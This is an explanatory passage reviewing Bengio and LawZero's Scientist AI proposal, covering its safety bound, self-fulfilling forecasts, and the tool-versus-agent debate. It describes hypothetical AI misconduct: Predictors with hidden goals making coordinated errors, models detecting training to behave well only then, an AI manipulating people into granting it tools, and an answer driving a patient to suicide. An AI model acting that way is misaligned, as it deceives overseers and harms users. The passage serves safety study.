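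An appendix to the paper gives a geometrical argument that when a Predictor answers many questions, large errors almost never fall mainly on a chosen few. Its errors on a million questions can be treated as a list of a million numbers whose squares have a fixed sum. If 100 of the questions are critical for safety and the errors point in a random direction, the critical questions will on average account for 0.01% of that sum. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for at least 1% is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁶⁰.

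The argument is weaker if errors are more likely in some directions than in others, as noted in the appendix. If the training objective gives little weight to mistakes about harm, predictors with a low loss could still be wrong about harm quite often. The design therefore requires that questions about harm make up a minimum share of training. This should help, but someone has to know which questions are about harm.

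R_shell is also hard to measure in practice. The bands that matter most contain capable Predictors with a low loss, but a network with random weights nearly always has a high loss. Researchers therefore can't generate many random networks and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. They note that finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but that finding none would not prove it.

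### Whether training favours them

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. They could become more common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that training does select for, such as how quickly a network learns.

This is plausible, but accidental links can be strong. Evolution never selected people for playing chess, yet selection for general intelligence made them able to. Likewise, a network that is good at planning its own reasoning might learn to predict faster, and the same ability might make a hidden goal more effective. Researchers could test for such links by comparing Predictors with the same loss and checking whether anything visible to the training algorithm correlates with dangerous behavior. If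 so, C_bad may be large.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, provided C_bad is finite |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued |
| Training does not concentrate on dangerous Predictors | Argued |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power | Assumed |
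| The Predictor understands statements as people mean them | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The exact posterior is safe to use behind the guardrail | Assumed; developers have to check it for each use |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose the guardrail allows answers that each raise the log odds of harm by just under 0.01. If the effects add up, 1,000 such answers raise the log odds by almost 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Developers would need some way to limit the total, such as a budget that every answer draws on.

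A simpler result does not depend on C_bad being small. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. The 2025 paper emphasized this result because it would mean that more computing power makes Scientist AI safer, whereas it may make current AI systems more deceptive. Like the theorem about BoMAI, however, the result does not specify how long this takes. The 2026 bound improves on it by covering every step of training.

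The theorem also doesn't cover harm from people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that people build on top of a Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It doesn't protect against someone who designs the training data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. And because the posterior also determines what counts as dangerous, the theorem excludes hazards that the data don't reveal.

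The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It suggests that researchers could further train an existing language model on contextualized data to see whether its reasoning becomes safer and more accurate. The real Predictor would not start from such a model, because the model would already have learned to imitate people. LawZero plans to build the system step by step and test each component.

### Predictions that make themselves true

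A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a trusted AI announces the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 5%, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Either forecast would be accurate. An AI rewarded for accuracy would tend to announce 99%, and so cause the bank to fail, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

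The 2025 paper suggested asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive but makes the forecasts less useful, because people want forecasts they can act on, and a forecast for a world where nobody hears it may be wrong in the real world.

The 2026 design instead asks the Predictor what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. An answer q is consistent if

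q = Q(y | x, the system answers q).

In the bank example, 5% and 99% are both consistent. The scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses between them, using a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm. Sometimes no answer is consistent, as when a forecast of heavy traffic makes every driver take another road. The scaffold then picks the answer that comes closest to being consistent.

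This is a good solution if the Predictor can accurately judge what each answer would lead to, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The data contain few cases of a trusted AI giving an answer, and they can't show what would have happened if it had given a different one at the same moment. The scaffold's rule is also a kind of goal, though at least people have written it down.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

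A Predictor might develop a goal during training without being rewarded for having one. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could pursue the goal only by making coordinated errors, which are rare and increase its loss. The Predictor also has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't follow a plan across conversations unless the plan is built into its weights or someone supplies a record of earlier ones.

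Their reply to Wei Dai's worry about BoMAI, that the prior could contain malicious simulated beings, is less convincing. They argue that if the posterior came to favor explanations of the data involving a hidden malicious agent, people could discover this by asking the Predictor for explanations, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the posterior would assign a higher probability to harm. This works if the explanation openly includes the agent's plans, but not if the simulated beings make the posterior itself underestimate a danger, because the theorem uses the posterior to measure danger.

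A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is that an AI may have learned something its answers don't reveal, as a doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to explain why. Scientist AI reduces the problem by making the Explainer put its reasons into sentences, which the Predictor evaluates. A false conclusion therefore requires false steps, and each step has to agree with the Predictor's answers to other questions. Knowledge that the system can't put into words could still go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues accept this and rely on their argument that harmful errors are rare.

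In one experiment, LawZero tested ordinary language models, not Scientist AI, and found that they could recognise dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and random noise added to their internal activity. Developers have used dropout in training, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained, and one with a hidden goal could then behave well only during training.

### Putting the Predictor in a loop

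Anybody with access to a Predictor can build an agent from it:

1. List 1,000 things a company could do next.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to increase the company's profits.
3. Do whichever scores highest.
4. Repeat.

The Predictor inside this loop has no goals, but the whole system pursues profit. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post by an outside critic, argues that LawZero has not thought through what success would bring, and that its system would have the same alignment failures as an agent.

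LawZero's answer is to control access. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave, because someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would reject questions whose answers are likely to cause harm. These rules might stop a careless user, but they would not stop someone who had stolen the weights or a company that ran its own Predictor and did not want to follow the rules.

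The loop also matters for self-modification. The Predictor can't edit its weights while people use it, and it doesn't store methods between questions. It can start other programs only if the scaffold lets it. But it could judge thousands of designs for a better AI, and helping to build more intelligent AI is one of its intended uses. Scientist AI therefore deliberately leaves open the route through designs and advice. Its developers hope honest advice will make that route safer.

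### Tools and agents

The argument about whether people would settle for an AI without goals is older than Scientist AI. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* He described Google Maps as a tool, and said an agent makes the same calculations as a tool but also carries out the result. He thought a powerful tool might help so much with the theory of Friendliness that all earlier work on it would become irrelevant, which is almost exactly what the forum commenter hoped for.

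Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), objected that showing people a plan is less simple than it sounds, because the AI has to choose what to show. If it chooses by the effect on the user, strange answers can score well. In an example from one of his readers, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this by never rewarding a Predictor for what its answers make people do.

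Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that one could find a predictive algorithm in the brain and simply run it on faster hardware. It took researchers about 30 years, new mathematics and a cluster of computers to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. No one could have done it with innate planning ability alone, so they had to invent a better algorithm and write it as a program. If he is right, a machine that outdoes human theorists must be able to invent algorithms, which is an ability it would also need to improve AI.

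The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AIs because they will be both cheaper and more intelligent. If human approval takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can at most double the trading speed. In chess, teams of a person and a computer once beat computers alone, but from about 2007 the person's mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

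On intelligence, Gwern argues that learning itself involves choices. An AI that can decide which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. For example, a medical trial that changes course as results come in often needs fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He is right about ability, provided the agent has learned when not to act, but an agent that can refrain from acting might not do so when it matters.

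So far the market has developed as Gwern argued it would. Lu and Bengio describe a shift from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and decide how to reach it. Supporters of Scientist AI reply that the scaffold can supply the agency. It can search databases, run simulations and choose the most informative experiment, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. If part of the scaffold learns which tools to use, it has to be judged by whether predictions become more accurate, not by its effects on the world.

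Scientist AI may be most competitive as a guardrail. Gwern's trading program is slow because it waits for a person, and a Predictor could check each trade much faster. A company could add this check to its agents and keep most of their speed. But the agents would still have goals, and the 2026 theorem would not show that the combination is safe.

Dung and Mai compared Scientist AI with six other approaches to safety and found that it was among the two with the fewest ways to fail, since some failures, such as deception, seem to require an agent. The main weaknesses they see are that agency might emerge anyway in any sufficiently capable system, and that a chatbot with no goals at first could still manipulate people into giving it more tools. They also expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Bengio and colleagues respond to the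 concern about capability by arguing that a good Predictor could in principle do whatever a language model can, because contextualized data contain everything the original text did, but they have not tested this.

If Dung and Mai are right about the disadvantage, a company that chose Scientist AI would fall behind its rivals. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which don't face the same pressure, would be better placed to build it.
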